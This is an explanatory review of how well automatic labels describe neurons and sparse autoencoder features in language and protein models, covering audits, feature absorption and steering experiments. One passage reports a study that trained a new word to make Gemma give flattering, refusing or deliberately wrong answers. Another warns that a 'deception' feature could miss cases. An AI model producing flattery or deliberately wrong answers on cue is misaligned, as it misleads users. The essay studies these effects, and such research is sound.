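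Later work used longer lists of concepts. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, compares 16,384 features with 562 concepts for individual amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. It finds labels for 13.7% of the features and leaves the rest unnamed. With an untrained dictionary the figure was 1.1%, so most of the matches are real. The 13.7% is a lower bound, because the method treats a missing annotation as proof that the concept is absent.

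A language model can produce a description for every feature, even one that matches nothing in a database. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features in another protein SAE. These descriptions may well be good, since a language model can describe patterns that no database lists. When Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 of their features, the descriptions could be used to predict how strongly new proteins would activate those features, with a median correlation of 0.72. But having a description for every feature is no evidence that every description fits. A failed database match is useful information, and it is lost when the method always produces a description.

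Features that do match a human label can share that label and still respond to different things. Three of Simon and Zou's features are labeled "TBDR beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in one family of receptor proteins. Only one is specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels more generally, but their F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611 are still high enough for the label.

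The score also depends on what counts as a hit. Another feature fires at only two positions in a type of protein domain (a section of the protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. It fires only inside the domain, so its precision is perfect, but its recall counted by amino acid is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it, which raises recall to 1.0. Their method makes sense for finding these domains in new proteins, but it's less suitable for describing the feature, because the feature responds to only two positions in the domain.

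Sometimes a feature seems to fire off-label because the database is missing an annotation. In Swiss-Prot, all but one of the proteins that strongly activated one feature were annotated with a pattern called the Nudix box. A second database, InterPro, lists the pattern for the remaining protein too.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried describing features without naming them. For each amino acid, they computed 44 numbers, mostly about the local shape of the chain, such as how sharply it bends and twists. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where a feature fires. In the second layer of ESM-2, this worked better than chance for 84% of features, compared with 42% for InterPro labels at the same level of detail. In the sixth layer, the figures were 94% and 68%. The shape measurements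 could also distinguish between features that had the same database label. However, "better than chance" is a low bar, and Setlur and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are. Biologists also can't use a classifier with 44 inputs in conversation as they would a name.

### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent words for a machine's concepts instead of borrowing the nearest human ones, because machines and people divide up the world differently. Their example is OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked sentiment reasonably well on a standard set of sentences. They would call its concept *sentiment<sub>M</sub>*, with M for machine. The new name is a reminder that this concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways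 that nobody has worked out yet. It also guards against confirmation bias, since researchers like to find human concepts in their models.

Researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn at least some machine concepts that are unfamiliar to them.

But a new name doesn't explain the concept. A reader can tell from *Sentiment<sub>M</sub>* that the concept differs from sentiment, but not how, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Nobody could learn a new word for every feature in a large SAE dictionary, either. Hewitt and colleagues want words general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative, which would probably rule out most of those features.

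Hewitt and colleagues also consider several objections, including that models will converge on human concepts as they grow, so the gap will close without new words. Protein models offer some support for this. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts to features in a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, but only 72 or 95, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder, in a version with 8 million. But the larger model may also have more concepts of its own. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people will never be able to follow why one meaningless word in a prompt changes a model's answer, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. The second point seems stronger to the extent that those abilities depend on concepts people lack, as in the chess case.

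Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome, as it would be to describe a house every time for lack of the word "house", and that short words combine easily into new ones like "houseboat". This makes the paper's claim weaker than its title, because the claim is now about convenience. Convenience still matters a great deal when the alternative is a formula with more than 30 terms.

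A third objection is that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would make new words unnecessary. Proponents of new words answer that such a map would be unmanageable for large models, and that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of the animal from the map alone. To researchers who would avoid abstraction altogether, they reply that any explanation still requires choosing a level of detail, and nobody wants a language model explained in terms of atoms. Neither reply shows that new words are the best form of abstraction, since ordinary phrases are abstractions too.

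### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, started as a copy of an ordinary word's. They then changed only these numbers, using 2,100 training examples. In each example, a question ended with a request for "a [new word] answer", and the answer had some property, such as being one sentence long.

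After training, they asked the model what the new word meant. To check the reply, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's synonym or description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each version of the prompt closed. A score above 100% means the answers had more of the property than the training examples did.

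| Property of the answers | New word | Description by the model | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
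| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The first synonym the model offered did even worse, averaging 25%. So most of the effect survived in a paragraph but not in a one-word label. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the paragraphs from Gemma's answers to 12 questions. These results are fairly good evidence for the objection that longer descriptions are enough, at least for these properties, except for the frequent use of "like", which the description captured poorly.

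Some of the synonyms worked even though no person would have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal first experiment, Gemma's suggestions for the one-sentence word included "lack", along with a false claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash cut the median from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had no exposure to the new word. A synonym that people would choose may not have the intended effect. "Detailed" was among the synonyms for the long-answer word, but "detailed" answers averaged 733 words, slightly fewer than the usual 778.

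A word can reliably affect a model in ways a person wouldn't expect from its ordinary meaning. This matters for feature labels because a language model writes most of them, and a person then reads them in the ordinary sense.

Some of the odd synonyms may simply be left over from a starting word. The words for flattery, refusals, wrong answers and "like" all started from the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for them included "unique", "unit", "individual" and "lone". The synonyms' effects were also often small. Asking for a "tiny" answer raised the average wrongness rating only from 1.3 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. "Lack" is harder to dismiss, since its effect was large and carried over to a second model.

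The experiments also don't directly test naming features. The researchers chose the properties in advance and created the training answers with plain English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so each property already had a human description. Another experiment came closer to a machine concept. It used answers that Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. When the researchers gave Gemma five examples of such answers in the prompt, 28% of its own answers had the property, compared with 67% when they used a trained word. The word lets a user ask for such answers, but it doesn't explain why Gemini assigns them a higher probability.

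## How often do labels mispredict which inputs a feature responds to?

Researchers picked most of the mislabeled features described so far to make a point, so these examples don't show how common the errors are. Huang and colleagues counted both silent cases and off-label cases for the GPT-2 XL labels, auditing only labels that should have done well.

### An audit of the best labels

About 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (0.6%) had a label with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of these neurons and built two sets of test sentences for each label.

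The first set was meant to find silent cases. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "ignore". The second set was meant to find off-label cases. The team searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. A simple program handled labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 is unreliable at it. The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

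On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its label (a precision of 0.64), so 36% were silent cases. Of the phrases on which it fired, only 50% fit the label (a recall of 0.50), so the other half were off-label cases. The average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the labels do carry information about their neurons, but someone who relied on one to predict when its neuron fires would often be wrong.

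Ignoring weak activations could remove some of the off-label cases. It couldn't remove any of the silent cases, because the neuron didn't fire even weakly in those, and it could add more of them.

The errors often had a pattern. The "days of the week" neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the team replaced the adjectives in its test sentences with their opposites, changing a "negligible" impact on the economy to a "drastic" one, the neuron responded about as strongly as before. "The size of a change" would probably have been a better label. Of the 100 labels with off-label errors that the team read by hand, at least six had errors involving opposites.

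More often, though, the off-label inputs had nothing to do with the label but formed a coherent group of their own. We would expect this from a neuron that responds to several concepts, and rewording a one-concept label wouldn't fix it. Using more neurons didn't help much either. The team trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels to predict whether an input fit a label. F1 rose to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

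These error rates also depend on how the auditors read the labels. More than 30% of all GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza ingredients, Italian food in general, or both. A broader reading would produce more silent cases and fewer off-label ones.

### How a wrong label gets a high score

Among the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score was no reason to trust one of these top-scoring labels more. All 300 simulation scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow tends to weaken any correlation, so a label scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.2.

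Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score well with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Of the ten excerpts behind the score, the five with top activations all contain "2000", and the label is right about them. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts in the corpus do, the chance of that is

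$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

About 99.5% of the time, the label gets a perfect score, although the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years it names. It would take nearly 700 random excerpts to have a 50% chance of catching the mistake. Testing both years equally often would reveal it almost at once and give a precision of 0.5.

A random sample can miss rare off-label inputs in the same way. If they appear in 1% of excerpts, a sample of five has only about a 5% chance of including one.

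The audit has the opposite bias. It gives each of the 20 phrases equal weight, however rare the phrase is in ordinary text. The 36% is an average over the kinds of input the label covers, so the rate in ordinary text, where common phrases dominate, could be higher or lower. Equal weighting is arguably better for a safety check, since the input that matters may well be rare.

### Swapping activations between prompts

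The second half of the audit tested the causal reading of a label, which is that the neuron also carries the labeled concept into the model's output. Huang and colleagues collected labels that referred to a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs, locations and people's names. These labels covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres.

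For each task, they took 256 pairs of prompts and replaced some neurons' activations on one prompt with those from the other, as in the example of "The year after 2023 is". They counted how often these swaps, which they called interchange interventions, changed the output as expected.

One study compared three ways of choosing neurons for a concept. The first picked neurons at random, the second picked those with the highest-scoring labels for the concept, and the third ignored labels and picked those that fired most on the relevant words and least on others. On most tasks, the neurons picked by label did no better than random ones. The only exception was labels about numbers, which did better than random selection but far worse than the third method.

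The labels failed partly because a single neuron has little effect on the output. The team found no task on which changing one neuron altered the output as expected. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons that the third method ranked highest, which is still about 1,280 neurons. A label could therefore describe its neuron correctly and still fail this test because the neuron's contribution is too small to detect. But the third method showed that the layer did contain groups of neurons that carried the concept, and the labels were little help in finding them.

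### Features that stay silent on similar text

SAEs should reduce the problem of mixed concepts, but they create another one. When an SAE feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature misses some examples of the concept. A better label would fix only the first case.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which the feature fired, ten of them from the top of its activation range, and asked for ten new passages like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatically generated label, and the resulting passages were less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because some labels were too general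 and imprecise.

They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 (2%) that fired on at most a fifth.

Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of these features may have scored low by chance. But if every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of this size, chance alone would put only about ten of the 1,347 at or below one half, which leaves most of the 82 unexplained.

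Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini could also make a feature look insensitive. To test for this, the team showed annotators real activating passages and asked how well another passage matched them, without saying where it came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the real ones, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages unrelated. So most of the failures were on text that a person would expect to activate the feature.

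Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven SAE designs they compared. The trend matters for labels because larger dictionaries also tend to have narrower features that look easier to name.

These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are. The team tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and that still fired on at least 90% of their own passages after the passages were shortened. These conditions removed about half of the features in the smaller of these dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Rare features and those that depend on a long context mostly went untested.

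### The coffee feature that fired on coffins

A feature with a wrong label but no gaps fires consistently on something other than what its label names. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several such features when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet with open tools. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a published set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

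The basic results held up. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Steering the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations changed its continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

The paper's title refers to another feature, number 30028 in layer 29, which is labeled "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", which is also the start of "coffin". When the team suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This effect matches the feature's activations and contradicts its label. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals".

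The team found other kinds of mismatch as well:

- A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" stayed silent on the word "coffee" alone but fired on "cup of poison".
- A feature for "climate change and its impacts" was active on more than 96% of all tokens.
- A feature for the word "this" reached its highest activation only on the special marker that opens every text.

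Features with similar labels also behaved differently. Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee, with different emphases such as cafés, cultural significance or drinks in general. The team wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. Three other features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the exact label "references to coffee", yet they fired on different parts of the same text and had different effects when used for steering.

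Steering sometimes had odd effects even when a feature's label looked reasonable. The unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a "tennis" feature at strength 1, it named soccer instead, and it named tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced "coffee" at strength 5 but "tea" at 6 and 8, where the grammar also began to break down. A "pigeons" feature made the model choose the American robin as its example of a bird.

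These steering results are weaker evidence than the activation results. The team fixed the random seed, so each output is one sample of what the model might have written. A small change to the activations in almost any direction might have changed baseball to soccer. Repeating each prompt with many seeds, and with random directions for comparison, would show how much of the effect came from the tennis feature.

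The paper doesn't give an error rate, because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern if anyone wants to use the method where safety matters. That seems a good reason not to trust a label without checking it, but the share of labels that are wrong could still be one in five or one in a hundred.

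Better labels would fix some of these failures. "The letters 'coff'" is a good description of feature 30028, and "the word 'exposure'" probably fits the hazards feature. The gaps that Tian and colleagues measured are harder to fix, because the feature doesn't respond to some inputs that belong with the rest.

### Why a feature skips some of its own examples

One source of these gaps is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named and explained in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It affects concepts that form a hierarchy, where a specific concept (the child) never occurs without a more general one (the parent). For example, the word "short" is a child of "starts with S", because it always starts with S, while most words that start with S are other words.

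Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction *p* and "short" by a direction *c*. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the activation that the SAE has to rebuild is *p* + *c*. It can do this in two ways:

1. The "starts with S" feature and the "short" feature both fire with strength 1. The reconstruction is perfect, and the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, is 2.
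2. The "short" feature changes its direction to point halfway between *p* and *c*, and fires alone with strength √2. The reconstruction is still perfect, because

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

but the penalty is now only about 1.41.

Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the "starts with S" feature switches off whenever the word is "short". Designs that limit the number of active features also favour it, because it needs one active feature instead of two. This solution works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the two concepts were independent, the merged direction would add an unwanted *p* whenever *c* occurred alone.

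Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The team then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have fired on.

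They found the same thing in a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as close to the model's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much to that direction.

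To see whether the model uses that contribution, the team set feature 1085 to zero and asked the model for the first letter of "short". This reduced the model's preference for the right answer far more than removing any other feature did. But once the team had taken out the part of feature 1085 that points toward "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect. So feature 1085, which a researcher would label "short", also carries the information that the word starts with S.

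The strongest examples for feature 6510 don't reveal these exceptions, because they do start with S. A correct label would be something like "starts with S, except for 'short'" and any other words the feature skips, which doesn't match any ordinary concept. If a "deception" feature had similar gaps, it might fail to activate on the deceptions for which the SAE has a more specific feature.

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one. Changing how many features may be active at once didn't solve the problem. In SAEs with few active features per token, first-letter features tended to be inactive on many tokens that fit their labels, while in those with many active features, they tended to activate on more tokens that didn't fit.

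### Whether the 2026 fixes work

Researchers usually measure absorption with the same spelling task. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they first train a simple classifier to find the direction for a letter in the model's activations. They then pick the SAE features that best detect the letter and count the words these features miss. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main "starts with S" feature misses three words out of ten and other features make up for all three, so the absorption score is 30%.

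Most fixes change the training so that it no longer favors absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs instead of one at a time. For each feature, it squares the activations across the batch, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose 25 words start with S and five of them are "short". The penalty for the two features is √25 + √5, or about 7.24, without absorption and √20 + √10, or about 7.63, with it. The usual sparsity penalty is instead lower with absorption, at about 27.1 compared with 30 without it. The new penalty applies only to pairs of features with similar directions, so that unrelated features don't merge.

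The main rival is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and trains each of them to rebuild the activations. A small dictionary has little room for a feature as specific as "short", so its general features have to cover such words themselves. A third design, OrtSAE, discourages features from having similar directions. Jin and colleagues compared all three with Batch TopK, a standard design that limits the number of active features:

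| SAE design | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B | Automatic label score, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.93 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.93 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.93 |

The fixes reduce absorption on this task by a factor of two to five on Gemma-2-2B, but none removes it. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the activations less accurately, but the difference is small. On a scale where 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged, Matryoshka scored 0.960 and C²R 0.963. Doubling the C²R penalty lowered absorption further but made reconstruction worse than Matryoshka's. The mathematical guarantee behind C²R depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs the team checked.

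*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) also reports less absorption, on both models it used, after breaking up the patterns in which words occur together during training. *HiPACE* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the problem, notes that Matryoshka designs did best on SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, when a moderate number of features were active.

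The automatic label score, shown in the last column of the table, was about 0.93 for all four designs, although absorption varied fivefold. A researcher who looked only at that score could not tell which of these SAEs had features with large gaps.

It is also uncertain how far the improvement extends beyond spelling. First letters are easy to test because nobody disputes which words start with S. For a concept like deception, researchers would first need a reliable set of examples, including unusual ones. Absorption is also probably not the only reason features fail to activate on inputs that fit their labels. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew, even though their designers meant them to handle large dictionaries better.

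### Error rates side by side

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that fit a neuron's label but didn't activate it | 36% | Huang and colleagues |
| Phrases that activated a neuron but didn't fit its label | 50% | Huang and colleagues |
| New passages that failed to activate an SAE feature, about 65,000 features | 6–8% | Tian and colleagues |
| New passages that failed to activate an SAE feature, a million features | 13–15% | Tian and colleagues |
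| Features with high-scoring labels that were silent on at least half of the new passages | 6% | Tian and colleagues |
| First-letter absorption on Gemma-2-2B, standard design | 19% | Jin and colleagues |
| First-letter absorption on Gemma-2-2B, with a fix | 4–8% | Jin and colleagues |

The drop from 36% to about 14% does not prove that SAE features have better labels than neurons. The 36% includes every case where a label's wording was too broad, while the 14% comes from a test without labels, on features that had already passed a filter. The 36% and the 50% can't be added, because the 36% is a share of the inputs that fit the label and the 50% is a share of the inputs that activate the neuron. The 6% in the fifth row is a share of features, not of inputs.

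Absorption rates count only cases where a feature fails to fire and another takes over, and only for one kind of concept. Rates from different papers may also not be comparable. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, counts "full" absorption only if the main features are almost zero and one other feature supplies at least 40% of what is missing from the letter's direction. The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study, such as the two dictionary sizes or the SAEs with and without a fix.

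## Does a label predict what a feature does to the output?

The error rates so far concern only a feature's inputs, but many researchers also use labels to predict what a model will do if they strengthen or remove a feature. Two results already give reason for caution. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron's label was little help in changing the output, and Ronge and colleagues got odd answers when they steered with coffee and tennis features. Other studies have tested such predictions directly, with mixed results.

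### Adding a feature's direction

If *h* is the activation vector at one layer and *ŵ* is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + c\,\hat{w}$$

The coefficient *c* sets how much of the direction to add, and a negative *c* pushes the activations the opposite way. The later layers then run as usual on *h'*.

The same coefficient can be small in one model and large in another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of *h* in the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they used coefficients of up to 1,000, 400 and 10. These are large changes, roughly a third to two thirds of the activation's length.

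Researchers can also remove a feature by subtracting whatever it contributes. Removal shows what the feature was doing on a particular input, whereas steering can push the activations well outside their normal range, where the model may behave in ways it never would otherwise.

### Why the input and the effect can differ

Neither the training of a sparse autoencoder nor most labeling takes the network's output into account. A feature's effect on that output depends on whether later layers use the feature and what they combine it with.

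Suppose a later neuron adds a feature's activation *f* to some other signal *g* and outputs ReLU(*f* + *g* − 5). The feature fires at 3 on two texts but changes the neuron's output on only one of them. On the first text, *g* is 0, so the neuron outputs 0 with or without the feature. On the second, *g* is 4, so the neuron outputs 2 with the feature and 0 without it. If a researcher steers the feature up to 10, the neuron fires on both texts, so the experiment produces an effect on the first text that the feature didn't have at its normal strength.

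Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of variation in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed a feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always changes the activations at its own layer along the same line, but few features had one consistent effect on the output in any of the three SAE designs they tested.

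They distinguish two kinds of feature. A *value-like* feature is tied to stable information, such as facts about Paris, so one might expect it to have similar effects wherever it fires. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, so the output it promotes depends on that word. The effects of pointer-like features mostly scattered in many directions. The effects of value-like features were more orderly but usually still covered several directions.

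A feature can be important even if its effects are scattered. One task gave the model arbitrary pairings, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find", and asked it to apply them. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally active sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. A label such as "applies a pairing from the prompt" might describe these features well, but nobody could use it to predict the next word without reading the prompt.

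A feature may reliably accompany a behaviour but have little control over it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features in two Gemma 3 models that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They discarded those that seemed to track the prompt's format, the answer letters or the topic, and intervened on the rest. These interventions shifted the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score more than interventions on randomly chosen active features did. But the model rarely changed its answer, and rewording the prompt or reordering the options could change which answer the intervention favoured. The label "wrong answer" would fairly describe when such a feature fires, but it would be a poor guide to the effect of removing the feature.

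### Twenty-nine features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to quantify such effects. Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature had made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, which suggested that steering might be a practical way to control a model. The study tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in the same model, steering with each one and measuring the results on multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

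The model kept most of its general knowledge at steering factors between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, many features had the effects their labels suggest. Raising the factor for the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and doing the same for "left-wing political ideologies" lowered it by 47%.

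The effect of the feature labeled "gender bias awareness" was harder to predict from its label. The gender-bias score rose by 10% as the factor went from −5 to 5, although a reader might expect more awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender in its answers. It also points out that the automatic labels describe the topic of the text on which a feature fires, which isn't enough to predict whether the feature will raise or lower bias. So "gender bias" may describe the inputs well, but "awareness" also implies a direction, which the top examples couldn't establish.

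The same feature raised the age-bias score by 13%, even though it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

These side effects don't always mean that a label is wrong. Views on abortion and immigration often go together in text, so a feature that is really about abortion could still affect both. In a few preliminary tests, written instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering. But even an accurate label for a feature's inputs leaves out much of what happens when someone turns the feature up.

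Two other features worked broadly as hoped. Steering toward either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias on all nine dimensions of the test. Steering toward "multiple perspectives and balance" at a factor of 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. The neutrality feature may have made the model slightly less accurate.

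That is useful if the aim is to reduce bias, but it doesn't prove that "neutrality" is the right label. A feature for hedging, or for the cautious tone of an official report, might lower the same scores. The measurements are also noisy, with ten sampled answers per question, and the 29 features are a tiny part of the dictionary's 34 million.

### A disclaimer feature at other strengths

Researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one typical strength, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength. One of their features in Qwen3-1.7B responded strongly to answers that begin with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each of five strengths.

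| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words (1 = unsteered) | Answers with little repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

The disclaimer rate fell to 34.4% at +500, though adding more of the feature should have kept it high if the feature simply produced disclaimers. The model also took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. One answer included "I am deep in contemplation and introspection." Words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words.

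Much of the text at +500 was also degraded, and most of the answers repeated whole phrases. The usual automatic check found no broken answers because it looks only for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row. The paper therefore describes the switch as only partly clean on Qwen, with fully coherent text in a minority of samples. This matters because a model that is breaking down also stops writing disclaimers. With another feature, labeled "metaphysical questions", philosophical vocabulary seemed to vanish at high strength, but 89% of those answers were word loops or nonsense.

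A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner results. Without steering, 97.2% of the answers contained a disclaimer and 5.6% spoke as a collective "we". At a coefficient of −200, 61.1% contained a disclaimer and 100% spoke as "we". The variety of words was 98% of normal, and 89% of the answers had little repetition.

The Gemma result is cleaner but less surprising. The researchers subtracted the feature, so anyone who trusted the label would have expected fewer disclaimers. Only the "we" voice was unexpected. On Qwen, they added the feature and got fewer disclaimers, which contradicts the label, but most of that text was damaged. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the label was incomplete and weaker evidence that it had the direction of the feature's effect backwards.

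The original label may also have been poorly worded. The authors later gave four of the feature's strongest examples to two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 without telling it where they came from. Both runs described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither returned "AI self-disclaimer", although half of the examples opened with a disclaimer. A researcher who started from either of these descriptions would have been much less surprised by output that sounded like a contemplative philosopher. The examples also came from the authors' own set of model answers, so labels based on a broad collection of text might have been different again.

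Nobody knows how common such switches are. The authors applied a fixed rule to 50 features of the Qwen model and got one candidate, which turned out to be repeated tokens separated by commas. They don't conclude that switches are rare, because at the strengths that changed Qwen's style, its text was usually already becoming incoherent.

They also tested features in combination. The model could still write a recipe after they subtracted any one of the disclaimer feature, a "philosophy of mind" feature or a "wonder/cosmos" feature at a coefficient of 500. Subtracting all three at once sometimes produced recipes in which made-up codes replaced the content, under titles such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Nothing in the three labels would lead a reader to expect this. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team pushed the activations about equally far in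 random directions. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, though they did other damage.

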